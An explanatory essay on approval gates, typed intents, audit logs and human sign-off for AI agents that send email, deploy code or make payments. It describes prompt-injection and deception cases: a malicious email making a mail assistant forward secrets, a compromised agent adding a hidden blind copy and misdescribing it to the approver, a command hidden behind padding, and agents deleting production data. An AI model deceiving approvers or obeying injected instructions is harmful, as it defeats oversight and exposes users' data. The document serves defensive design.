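A harness can log every command in full, along with its output and a copy of each script. A coding agent's log shows which files the agent read, which tests failed and what it changed in response. A typed intent to release the finished build would contain very little of this. The log also needs no schema, so it can preserve a fact that nobody expected to matter.

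Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar advantage for rereading the full log, which scored 0.127 AUC higher than the prose account on two rules that depended on what messages said, including one against passing on private information. In one set of tests, customers could also use tools, and the accounts often failed to record who had acted, which led to false alarms. They therefore recommend keeping the original logs and having a person consult them before any serious decision.

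The difficulty is finding the relevant part. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a tool that adds structure to a freeform session (the name is an acronym and has nothing to do with a broker's ledger). It runs alongside an unmodified coding agent and builds a graph in three layers:

1. Ordinary code copies the session transcript and splits it into trace records, such as one tool call or one message.
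2. A language model groups related records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output or a file the agent produced.
3. The model groups those into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing and validating, and draws links labelled "uses", "produces", "checked by" or "supports".

A reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's final message and follow the links back to the files and tests behind it. In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how nearby functions handled missing nodes, added a guard for that case, and wrote and ran another test. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph of links showed which test covered which behaviour. Someone approving a deployment would want this information, which a typed intent containing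 only the build's digest doesn't provide.

The first layer is reliable for what the transcript captured, but the model infers the other two, and Kim and colleagues warn that its groupings and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They haven't measured how often. LEDGER keeps the original records visible so that a reviewer can check the graph, though checking uses up some of the time LEDGER saves. It also can't supply information that the session never contained, such as an approval that nobody recorded.

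*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. It treats permission as a separate thing to log, because knowing which agent acted doesn't establish whether it was allowed to.

It seems best to keep both kinds of record and link them. If the agent prepares the mailing in a freeform session, the intent can include the digest of that session's log. The typed record shows who approved the mailing and what the broker sent, and the session log shows how the agent chose the recipients.

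### What a typed record leaves out

An intent records what the agent proposed but not why. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of Agent Flight Recorder because reasoning traces vary between models and versions, may contain private or proprietary material, and are sometimes subject to contracts that forbid logging them.

A designer could add a `reason` field for the agent to fill in, which would help a reviewer notice some mistakes. For example, the reviewer could see a mismatch if the reason was "notify everyone affected by the outage" and the recipients were all on the basic plan. But the model would supply the reason, as it does the declared purpose in AgentCap, so the broker shouldn't base a verdict on it.

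An agent's inputs are better evidence of why it acted than the model's own account. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists the origin of each input among the things an action record needs, along with the arguments, the approval ID, the number of executions and the time. If the ledger shows that the agent read a customer's reply just before it added customer 09931, and that the ID came from that reply, an auditor has a good explanation. This still doesn't prove what caused the choice, since the agent may have read many things before it wrote the intent.

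The record can also differ from the state of the world. The intent has the precondition that nobody has already sent the notice, and the broker checks this against the company's mailing log. If a support manager has already sent the same text from a personal mailbox, the check still passes, the ledger records that it passed, and the customers get two emails. Likewise, a deployment receipt can show that the hosting service replaced release r118 without showing that customers can still pay for their orders.

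An auditor can narrow this gap with evidence that the broker didn't produce, such as the email provider's bounce reports, the hosting service's own logs or a few phone calls to customers. The identifiers in the receipt let the auditor ask the provider about a particular message, but an effect that bypassed the broker has no receipt.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Some companies will have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

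The article specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Their logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

This duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Under the new timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the requirement takes effect on two dates:

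- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the earlier date as 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

An agent that emails customers about outages or deploys an online shop probably isn't high-risk under these lists, but one that scores job applicants' CVs generally would be. Article 12 doesn't mention typed intents, approval fields or hash chains. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it requires automatic recording but doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. A well-kept log of freeform calls might therefore satisfy Article 12 if the log captures the events relevant to the three purposes.

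## Which actions should wait for a person

A coding agent may read 40 files and run the tests a dozen times before it proposes a deployment. If a person had to approve every step, the company would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls it an "anti-pattern" to send every action to a reviewer regardless of risk, because reviewers get tired and start approving requests without reading them properly.

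The UT Austin slides instead sort an agent's actions into five tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read a repository, inspect logs | Automatic, with narrow credentials |
| Local, reversible | Edit a private working copy of the code, run tests | Automatic, with a record of the changes and cleanup afterwards |
| Shared, reversible | Open a draft pull request, create an object in a staging area | Notify people and use a stable identity |
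| External, consequential | Send an email, publish a grade, deploy | A person approves the exact effect |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a root key | Two people approve, or someone uses a break-glass procedure |

A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a code change before it is merged into the main version. A break-glass procedure lets someone skip the usual approval in an emergency, but requires stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards.

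In the email job, looking up the 120 customers falls in the first tier, writing the draft in the second, and asking to send it in the fourth. In the deployment job, the release falls in the fourth tier, or in the fifth if it also deletes a column from the production database.

An action's tier depends on its impact, not on how hard it is to carry out. Grigorev's coding agent removed two websites with a single command, while a month of edits in a private working copy affects nobody else.

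### Control and reversibility

The order of the tiers reflects two properties of an effect: whether it leaves the organisation's control, and whether the organisation can undo it. These often go together, but not always:

| | The company can undo it | The company can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| It stays inside the company | Editing a draft | Deleting the only copy of a table |
| It reaches outsiders | Deploying a release that the team can roll back | Emailing 120 customers |

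The slides put email and deployment in the same tier, although a team can roll back many releases and nobody can recall a delivered email. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, classifies them differently, and its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending communications, making payments and permanent deletion as irreversible actions. If a company combined that list with the slides' fifth tier, every reply to a customer would need two approvers. The fifth tier makes more sense if it covers only actions that are irreversible and would cause serious harm if done wrong.

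Some changes also become harder to undo over time. IMDA gives the example of a change that leads to a contract or a sale. An agent can correct a wrong price on a website in seconds, but the company may have to honour orders placed before then.

### The last point at which someone can stop it

A gate should come after the agent has settled the details of an action and before the company loses the ability to stop it. The position differs between processes:

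| Process | Steps | Where the gate belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Draft, queue, send | Before the message leaves the company's own queue |
| Deploying | Pull request, merge, release | Before the release, or before the merge if merging starts the release |
| Paying | Prepare, submit to the bank, settle | Before submission |
| Deleting | Hide the records, erase them, erase the backups | Before the first step that destroys a copy nobody can recreate |
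| Changing access rights | Request, grant, use | Before the grant |

If the gate came before drafting, the reviewer would see only "email the customers affected by Tuesday's outage". They would have no text or recipient list to check, and the agent could still pick the wrong customers after the approval. If the gate came after sending, the reviewer could apologize for a mistaken email but couldn't stop it.

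The company can delete a message that is still in its own queue. Once it has handed the message to the email provider for delivery the next morning, it can stop delivery only if the provider accepts cancellations.

The last point at which a deployment can be controlled can be the merge, because many teams configure their repository so that a merge starts the release automatically. In those repositories, an agent with permission to merge can also deploy, even if its list of operations doesn't include `deploy_release`.

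A company can cancel a payment on its own until it submits the payment to the bank. After that, it needs help from the bank or the recipient. For deletions, the company can give itself more time to cancel by having the agent hide records for 30 days before they are erased. The agent can then hide records without approval, and a person needs to approve only the erasure.

A person must approve a grant of access rights before the agent makes it, because revoking access doesn't undo what someone did with it. An administrator can revoke access in seconds, but if the wrong person had access to the customer table for an afternoon, revoking it doesn't delete any copy they made.

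The pause also has to be in the right place in the software. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the example of an application that writes social media posts, and recommends building the approval into the component that performs the "post" operation. The alternative is to put it in the system that receives the request. In either place, the gate applies however the agent arrived at the post. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an equivalent for scripts, where model-written code runs until it calls a connector that requires approval, and waits there.

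A gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims waits up to seven days, and a second sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. The UT Austin slides say never to treat an unavailable operator as permission, and IMDA recommends denying the action when supervisors are unreachable.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule can help decide which actions need a gate. Review pays when:

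`p × c × L > R + D`

Here `p` is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, `c` is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and `L` is the loss if the action goes ahead. `R` is the cost of the reviewer's time, and `D` is the cost of the delay.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose 2% of customer mailings contain an error that would cost £2,000, and the reviewer catches 70% of them. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × £2,000 = £28. If the reviewer's time costs £5 and the delay £3, the review is worth its £8 cost. Suppose edits to internal help pages have the same error and catch rates, but an error costs only £20 and a review costs £1 in total. Each review then prevents an average loss of 28p, so it isn't worth doing.

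The answer also depends on how much else the reviewer has to read. Suppose the company has ten mailings and 190 help-page edits a day, and that reviewing all 200 would lower the catch rate from 70% to 10%:

| Per day | Review only the mailings | Review everything |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented on mailings | £280 | £40 |
| Loss prevented on edits | £0 | £7.60 |
| Cost of review and delay | £80 | £270 |
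| Net result | £200 gain | £222.40 loss |

Adding gates for the edits makes the mailings less safe, because it leaves the reviewer less time to read them. At these prices, reviewing a mailing breaks even at a catch rate of 20%. If the rate falls below that, the company could remove the mailing gate, but it would still expect to lose £40 per mailing, so it would do better to remove the gates on the edits.

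The rule also helps explain why the slides require two people for destructive actions. Suppose a database deletion has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a wrong deletion would lose £1 million, and one reviewer would catch half of such errors. That reviewer prevents an average loss of £500. A second, independent reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors prevents another £250, which probably covers the cost of several minutes of their time. The second reviewer prevents less if both look at the same misleading screen.

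Delay can make an action that would otherwise need approval too costly to hold. If the shop is down and losing £500 a minute, a 20-minute wait for approval of a fix costs £10,000. Break-glass procedures are meant for this situation.

I would be cautious about treating the formula as more than a way to rank operations.

 

Past mistakes are a poor guide to `p` when someone is trying to manipulate the agent, because an attacker will aim for the actions nobody reviews. Few companies can put a reliable price on a privacy breach. The formula also leaves out the loss when a reviewer rejects a correct action.

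### Plans, single actions and batches

A person can approve a plan, each action in turn, or a batch of similar actions:

| What the person approves | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The wrong approach, before the agent has spent time on it | Wrong recipients, amounts or builds, which the agent hasn't chosen yet |
| Each action | A wrong value in that action | A harmful total, or anything at all once the reviewer is tired |
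| A batch | A wrong total or a pattern across the items | One bad item among many good ones |

For complex work, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. This is useful for a deployment, where the reviewer might move the database backup ahead of the migration. The release still needs its own approval gate, because the finished build didn't exist when the reviewer read the plan.

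Batches work best when the items are alike. The 120 customers get the same notice, so a reviewer can read it once and check the list. A batch of 120 refunds has a different amount and reason in every row, so the screen should put the largest refunds and any new bank accounts at the top. The reviewer should also be able to remove one item and approve a new intent for the rest.

A company can make approval of a plan stricter by turning the plan into limits that software enforces. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the data privacy company Terminal 3 describes an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense limits and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The maximum total includes a margin above base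 salaries, so it wouldn't by itself catch a small overpayment to one employee.

Some tools also offer standing approvals. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, an approval to edit files lasts for one session, but an approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Standing approvals avoid many interruptions, but a later command may resemble the approved one and do something else. In IMDA's example, a developer approves a `curl` command that fetches documentation, and a later version adds an instruction that writes a file. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if its monitor flags the new command as suspicious. A typed intent to fetch a page would have no field for the extra instruction.

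### Harmless steps and revealing reads

Suppose the accounts agent may update contact details in the supplier register without approval, and may pay small invoices if the account number matches the register. On Monday, a forged letter leads it to change a supplier's bank account. On Tuesday, it pays an invoice to the new account. The payment passes its check because the agent changed the record the check relies on.

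The change to the register was internal and easy to reverse, so it would normally fall in a low tier, but it needs a gate because a later payment depends on it. The company can find such cases by asking, for each operation on its list, which gates or checks rely on data that the operation can change.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, warns that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences that turn small errors into large failures. It recommends controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk ones on its own. A broker with a record of the session, as in Errico's design, can do this by raising the tier of a later action. For example, once the agent has read customers' personal data, any message to an outsider could require approval.

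Reading belongs to the lowest tier, but a read can disclose data. When an agent opens a web page, it sends the address to the site's owner, and a manipulated agent could put a customer's details in that address. By default, CodeBuddy lets the agent read files freely but asks before it makes a network request. This is a sensible boundary between reads that need approval and reads that don't.

OWASP describes a personal assistant whose only job is to summarise incoming mail, but whose mail plugin can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read mail, logging in with read-only access, or having the user review every draft and press "send". The first two seem better, since the assistant never needed to send mail and neither remedy takes up anyone's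 attention.

### Delays, staged releases and rollback

The broker can also limit the damage from a mistake without a gate. It could hold a message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it, send the notice to six customers before the other 114, or roll the shop back to release r118 after a bad deployment.

If nobody looks at a message, an approval gate keeps it unsent, but a send delay lets it go out. A delay therefore suits messages that the company would otherwise send without approval, and it shouldn't replace a gate that the company has decided it needs.

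A staged release reduces `L` in the review rule. In the mailing example, which uses invented figures, suppose an error would affect every customer equally and someone would always notice it after the first six emails. The loss would fall from £2,000 to £100, and a review would prevent an average loss of only £1.40, less than its £8 cost. Staging works for a broken link, which the first customers will probably report, but not for a wrongly added recipient, who may be in the second group and may never complain.

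Deploying in stages can also catch problems that no reviewer could see in advance, such as a checkout page that slows down under real traffic. A team can give the new version to 1% of users, watch the error rate, and continue only if it stays normal.

Rollback works only if the earlier state still exists. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with his database, so backups need to be somewhere the agent can't delete them. Even then, restoring a whole database to fix one bad edit discards every correct change made since the backup. The Nextgov opinion piece *When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience* (2025) therefore urges US agencies to buy tools that reverse specific actions without a full restore, and to practise using them.

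### What official guidance recommends

IMDA's framework recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or paying
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a chosen amount

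In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, IMDA prefers approval controls in the surrounding system to prompt instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". The code freeze in the Replit case was a prompt instruction.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend that a person approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and deletion of critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which protects the evidence an auditor would need.

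The agencies suggest that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. One malicious text could mislead all of the agents, so it seems safer to treat their agreement as an extra filter than as a form of approval.

OWASP also calls for human approval of high-impact actions. According to the security firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, Excessive Agency rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks to third in 2026. The new ranking weights incident data at 25%, so the rise may partly reflect the change in method.

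These recommendations are not legally binding, and they leave companies to decide what counts as "high-impact". The joint guidance does list factors to assess: an action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

### The case for supervision after the fact

IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. At the loosest of its four levels of human involvement, the agent finishes its task without waiting for approval, and people may audit it later. An auditor can spend 20 minutes on one action instead of 20 seconds, and can see complaints, bounced emails and other results that didn't exist when the agent acted.

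Dayos, a business automation company, uses this approach for part of its own IT support. In IMDA's case study, it scored each type of ticket by the severity of an error, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
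| 30% | Account-chart updates, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security and permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos is stricter about deployments than the UT Austin slides, which allow them with exact approval. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rates, so it can't show whether the tiers are in the right place.

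The main objection to supervision after the fact is that some damage can't be repaired. OWASP similarly says that logging and rate limits reduce the damage from an agent with too much power but don't prevent it. Dayos describes every action in its first group as reversible, which seems optimistic for password resets and access requests. If an impostor obtains a reset, the company can change the password again, but the impostor may already have read the mailbox. Requiring the user's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one who confirms.

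The time between audits therefore has to be shorter than the time an error takes to cause lasting harm. An error on an internal help page can probably wait two weeks for an audit. Granting access to customer data can do lasting harm within minutes, so it needs an approval gate even though the access takes only seconds to revoke.

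## What an approval must be tied to

The email agent asks in a chat, "Shall I tell customers about Tuesday's outage?", and m.osei, who approves mailings, answers "yes". This approves a goal, which the agent could meet by sending a short notice to 120 customers or an apology offering a refund to all 12,000. If m.osei instead accepts the intent with the digest `8e21...`, the approval covers only one text and one list of recipients.

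In the preprint *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval is useful only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" in the chat meets neither condition. They cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

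### The approval record

An approval can be a small record of its own. This invented one has the five fields that the UT Austin slides recommend:

```json
{
  "intent_sha256": "8e21...",
  "approver": "m.osei",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-14T13:58:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-14T14:13:00Z",
  "nonce": "f3a9..."
}
```

The intent contains the recipients, the content digest, the preconditions and the requester, so `intent_sha256` covers all of them. m.osei can't approve the recipients without also approving the wording. A different agent can't use the approval, because its intent would have a different requester.

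The `approver` has to come from the person's login, and the broker must check that this person may approve this kind of action. Cloudflare's sample code takes the approver's name as an ordinary argument, so a developer who copies it needs to add a login check. The sample also uses a workflow ID, with no digest of the expense claim, to identify what the person approved. That may be adequate if the workflow pays the claim it already holds, but an auditor couldn't tell from the approval what the approver saw.

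An auditor can use `issued_at` to confirm that the approval came before the email and to look up who had permission to approve mailings at that moment. `expires_at` allows 15 minutes, as in the slides. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example for a narrowly defined action. Neither figure is based on evidence, and the right limit depends on how quickly the relevant facts change.

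The `nonce` is a random number that the broker accepts only once. Without it, an agent could present the same approval twice within the 15 minutes. The nonce prevents a second execution from starting, whereas the idempotency key only helps the provider recognise a retry. This matters most when the provider doesn't honour keys. If the approver signs the record, the signature has to cover the nonce. Otherwise, as *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out, someone could present an old proof under a fresh nonce.

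The broker's checks fit in a few lines:

```python
def execute(intent_id, approval):
    intent = stored_intents[intent_id]     # not a copy from the agent
    require(authentic(approval))
    require(may_approve(approval.approver, intent))
    require(sha256(canonical(intent)) == approval.intent_sha256)
    require(now() < min(approval.expires_at, intent.expires_at))
    require(policy_allows(intent))
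    require(preconditions_hold(intent))
    require(mark_used_once(approval.nonce))
    return perform(intent)
```

If any `require` fails, the function stops. `mark_used_once` has to check and mark the nonce in one indivisible step, or two copies of the broker could both find it unused. It also has to run before the effect, for the same reason that the broker records its verdict first. If the effect came first, a crash could leave the approval usable after customers had already received the email.

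The first line of the function matters because software can verify one request and then execute another. In ASU (Agent Step-Up), built by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent gets only an approval ID, and the system executes the request it stored. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs, the system returns an error and runs nothing.

ASU's approver signs with a passkey on a phone, so an outsider with the public key can verify the approval later. In the tests, the phone stopped no more attacks than a trusted screen on the agent's own machine, but none of the tests compromised that machine's display. The phone is therefore worth using mainly when the machine may be compromised, or when the company has to prove the approval to someone else.

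### A 121st customer

The mailing is due to go out at 14:05, and the agent finds one more affected customer after m.osei has approved it:

| Time | Event | Intent digest |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | m.osei accepts the mailing to 120 customers | `8e21...` |
| 14:00 | The agent resubmits the mailing with 121 customers | `c70b...` |
| 14:00 | The broker finds that the digest doesn't match the approval, refuses, and sends nothing | `c70b...` |
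| 14:01 | The agent withdraws the old intent and requests approval for the new one | `c70b...` |
| 14:04 | m.osei accepts, which creates a new approval with its own nonce | `c70b...` |
| 14:05 | The broker repeats every check and sends 121 emails | `c70b...` |

The digest check refuses this addition, even though the customer should obviously get the notice, because it can't tell a correct addition from one that an attacker planted in a customer's reply. Comparing the number of recipients would be less annoying but much weaker, because an agent could swap one customer for another and still have 120. In a similar exercise in the UT Austin slides, one score changes after someone approves the grades of 120 students. The course, roster and student count stay the same, and only the digest of the score file changes.

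The slides recommend that a refusal include the reason, the current state and a proposed next intent. For the second request, trusted software can compare the two intents and show "1 customer added, none removed, text unchanged" at the top of the screen, so m.osei doesn't have to reread the whole list.

The agent could also leave the approved mailing unchanged and submit a separate intent for the extra customer. This is tidier, but one recipient is below the number that requires approval at the company, so the broker would send that email without a review unless it kept a running total of recipients.

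### When the branch has moved

A deployment can fail the checks even when nobody has altered the intent. At 13:58, a team lead approves the release of build `41b7...`, on the precondition that the newest commit is `a83f...`. At 14:03, a colleague merges a security fix, and the newest commit becomes `e19c...`. The digest still matches, the approval hasn't expired and its nonce is unused, but `preconditions_hold` fails and the broker refuses. The approved build doesn't contain the fix, so the agent has to build from `e19c...`, run the tests again and submit a new intent.

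The broker should also cancel the old approval, under the slides' rule that an approval ends once the facts behind it change. Otherwise, if someone reset the branch to `a83f...` at 14:08, the approval would work again, and the team lead wouldn't know that the security fix had been added and then removed.

Strict preconditions can invalidate too many approvals. In a repository where people merge changes every few minutes, requiring that the newest commit stay the same would invalidate nearly all of them. A team working there might require only that release r118 is still running and that the build comes from a reviewed commit. It would then sometimes release a build without the latest fix, which is tolerable if the fix changes a page's layout but not if it closes a security hole.

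### What the approver sees

If the approval screen shows the agent's summary, the approver agrees to the summary, but the approval record covers whatever is in the intent. The broker, or other software the agent can't influence, therefore has to generate the screen from the same intent it will execute.

Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks a compromised agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes the email accurately except for that copy. The researchers asked 15 current language models to approve or refuse the request. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown a card that the system had generated from the stored call.

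Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the generated card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text in place of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Evidently, a real card should show the email as the customer will see it.

No people took part in these tests. One of the simulated approvers accepted the agent's text as true whenever it was on screen. When the agent forged its descriptions, 54% of attacks got past this approver, even if the card also showed the true details. Removing the agent's explanation reduced this to 5%. The models weren't misled in this way, but it seems safest to leave the explanation out or collapse it.

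Attackers can also manipulate a generated card through the values on it. In one of the researchers' examples, an attacker puts 3,000 blank characters before a shell command to push it out of view. ASU replaces such a run with a marker that gives its length, and it keeps field names chosen by the agent separate from its own labels. It also lists every recipient in the card's title, which works for two people but not for 120. For the mailing, the top of the screen could show the number of recipients, anyone the company has never emailed before and anyone whose ID came from an untrusted source, with the full list below.

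### Payments as a precedent

Banks in the EU have had to work this way for years. PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, requires strong authentication for many online payments. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a rule called dynamic linking:

- the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee
- the authentication code must be specific to both
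- the bank may accept the code only for that amount and payee
- any change to either makes the code invalid

If an attacker replaces the supplier's account number after the accountant has confirmed a payment, the code no longer works. Article 4 allows the bank to accept each code only once. Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the integrity of the information it displays, which is similar to the rule about generating the screen.

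The regulation also covers a case similar to the supplier register problem described earlier. Under Article 13, a payer must use strong authentication to add someone to a list of trusted payees, but later payments to that person can be made without it.

Dynamic linking covers less than a digest of the whole intent. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to the list of payees. Read literally, that rule would let someone swap the amounts due to two suppliers without invalidating the code. An email has no amount to link a code to. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, 20% of attacks succeeded when the card showed only payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed everything.

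W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) specifies a way to do this in a web browser. The merchant passes the payee and amount to the browser, which displays them in a way that the merchant's page can't bypass. When the buyer confirms, the buyer's device signs those details together with a challenge from the bank, and the bank compares them with the payment it expects. The bank would therefore catch a merchant who told it one amount and the browser another. The merchant corresponds roughly to an agent, and the bank to a broker.

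The specification also explains why a bank shouldn't put the payment details in the challenge of WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. The challenge is meant to prevent replays, there is no common format for putting payment details in it, and nothing displays its contents to the user. ASU does put its digest in the challenge, so it depends on its own web page to show the matching card, which is an explicit assumption in its formal proofs. Secure Payment Confirmation removes that dependence for payments, but it has no fields for a mailing or a deployment.

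W3C (2023) linked the technology to PSD2 and to evidence of the user's consent when it announced the first Candidate Recommendation. The July 2026 version is still a Candidate Recommendation draft, and the working group must show two independent implementations that work together before the specification can advance.

### Proof of presence and proof of consent

In 2026, several companies began offering proof that a person, not a program, had responded to an agent's request. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, warns against treating this as proof of approval. The evidence a system can collect supports quite different claims:

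| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A touch on a security key | Someone was at the device | Who it was |
| A matching face or fingerprint | The sample matches the enrolled user | Whether it is a live sample or a recording |
| A liveness check | A living person was there | Whether that person agreed to anything |
| A signature over the intent's digest, given on a trustworthy screen | The key's holder confirmed these details | Whether they understood them or acted freely |

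A camera can capture someone's face while they are using a device for something else, so the US standards institute NIST requires an explicit step in that case, such as tapping a button, as Gervais notes. This step shows only that the person meant to log in. World's AgentKit offers "programmable proof of unique human", according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. That claim is even more general and doesn't concern any particular action.

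In Tsipursky's example, an employee approves a machinery purchase with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The scan still correctly identifies the employee, but she never agreed to the new order.

In September 2026, the biometrics company iProov published the experimental Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), which attempts to connect the two kinds of proof. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* reports that the software released with HAPS is only a partial implementation, and that the specification doesn't prescribe how to prove presence.

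In October, iProov launched a service based on HAPS. iProov says the service shows a named approver the exact action, checks the approver's face and issues a single-use credential for that action, which stops working if the amount or destination changes. Gervais warns that an attacker may be able to replay or inject a recording of another person's face, so the check could be fooled even though agents "will never have faces", as the company's chief executive says.

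Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two competing products that take a similar approach. With Hypr's product, a human supervisor approves sensitive operations using a passkey. Proof's product signs evidence linking a person's verified identity to the terms they approved. Work on common standards is at an early stage. *Verified Human Root* (Zagarella, 2026), for instance, is an individual's draft that expires in February 2027. A passkey and a trustworthy screen are probably enough to approve an outage notice without a face scan.

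### Waiting, editing and standing approvals

Cloudflare's approval workflows can wait for months or years. The 15-minute limit should therefore start when a person accepts the request, not when the agent makes it. The broker should also check the preconditions when the approver opens the request, so that nobody reviews a mailing that can no longer go out. If the company wants to send the notice at nine the next morning, the intent should contain the sending time. The approval can then last until shortly after nine, provided the broker rechecks everything just before sending.

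The broker denies a request that nobody answers, but the ledger should record it as expired, because "rejected by m.osei" would be false if m.osei never saw it. If m.osei presses "accept" after the request expires, the broker has to refuse the approval and ask again.

An edit by the reviewer also creates a new intent, even if it only corrects a typo. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) recommends that the reviewer write a comment and that the agent then revise the proposal and put it back in the queue. The agent could change something else at the same time, so the screen has to show every difference from the previous version. Letting the reviewer edit the text directly is quicker, but the reviewer then approves their own work. That is fine for a typo, but a second person should approve a new bank account number.

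Some approvals cover more than one action. ASU's approver can tick "allow similar", which permits a set number of uses with the same recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, but allows other details, such as the amount, to vary within limits. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to extend such an approval to a new recipient. The option reduced the attack's success from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive approver. With a careless one, it raised success from 30% to 70%, because a single tap also approved the later uses.

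### Agents that approve for one another

If a second agent could use m.osei's login, it could produce an approval with the right digest, a valid name and a fresh nonce without any person seeing the request. The approver's key therefore has to be on a device that no agent can operate. Asking another agent for a second opinion doesn't replace this. In another case from the red-team exercise, two agents correctly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify their owner's identity through the owner's chat account, which might itself have been compromised.

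In July 2026, an individual submitted a draft to the IETF on binding human authorisation to an action. Its record format would help here. It lists named people, each with their own signature over the action's digest, and can require two different humans. Missing evidence counts as no authorisation. Microsoft's approval design for its Agent Governance Toolkit, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, similarly does not accept a language model's output as a human approval.

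When one agent delegates work to another, a company may let the second agent act under an earlier permission, but Gervais recommends that the records distinguish these actions from those a person has just confirmed.

### Comparing approvals with effects

All of these checks happen before an effect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes a test for afterwards, which compares the ledger with the world in both directions. The auditor records the state of everything the agent can change, before and after a run. `D` is the collection of changes between the two states, and `S` is the collection of ledger entries for irreversible actions that the system approved and successfully executed. The auditor reduces every item to its operation and target, and the run passes only if:

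`D = S`

Repeated items count separately, so two identical deletions under one approval fail the test. If a change has no entry, something bypassed the gate. An entry without a change is either false or the result of an outside service failing without reporting it. An approved deletion that hits the wrong table produces both mismatches. An approved action that fails, and that the ledger records as failed, isn't part of `S` and doesn't affect the test.

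As written, the formula counts entries marked as executed without checking that each has an approval. It relies on the system never writing such an entry without one. The entries for each action share a request ID, so an auditor can easily check for the approval as well.

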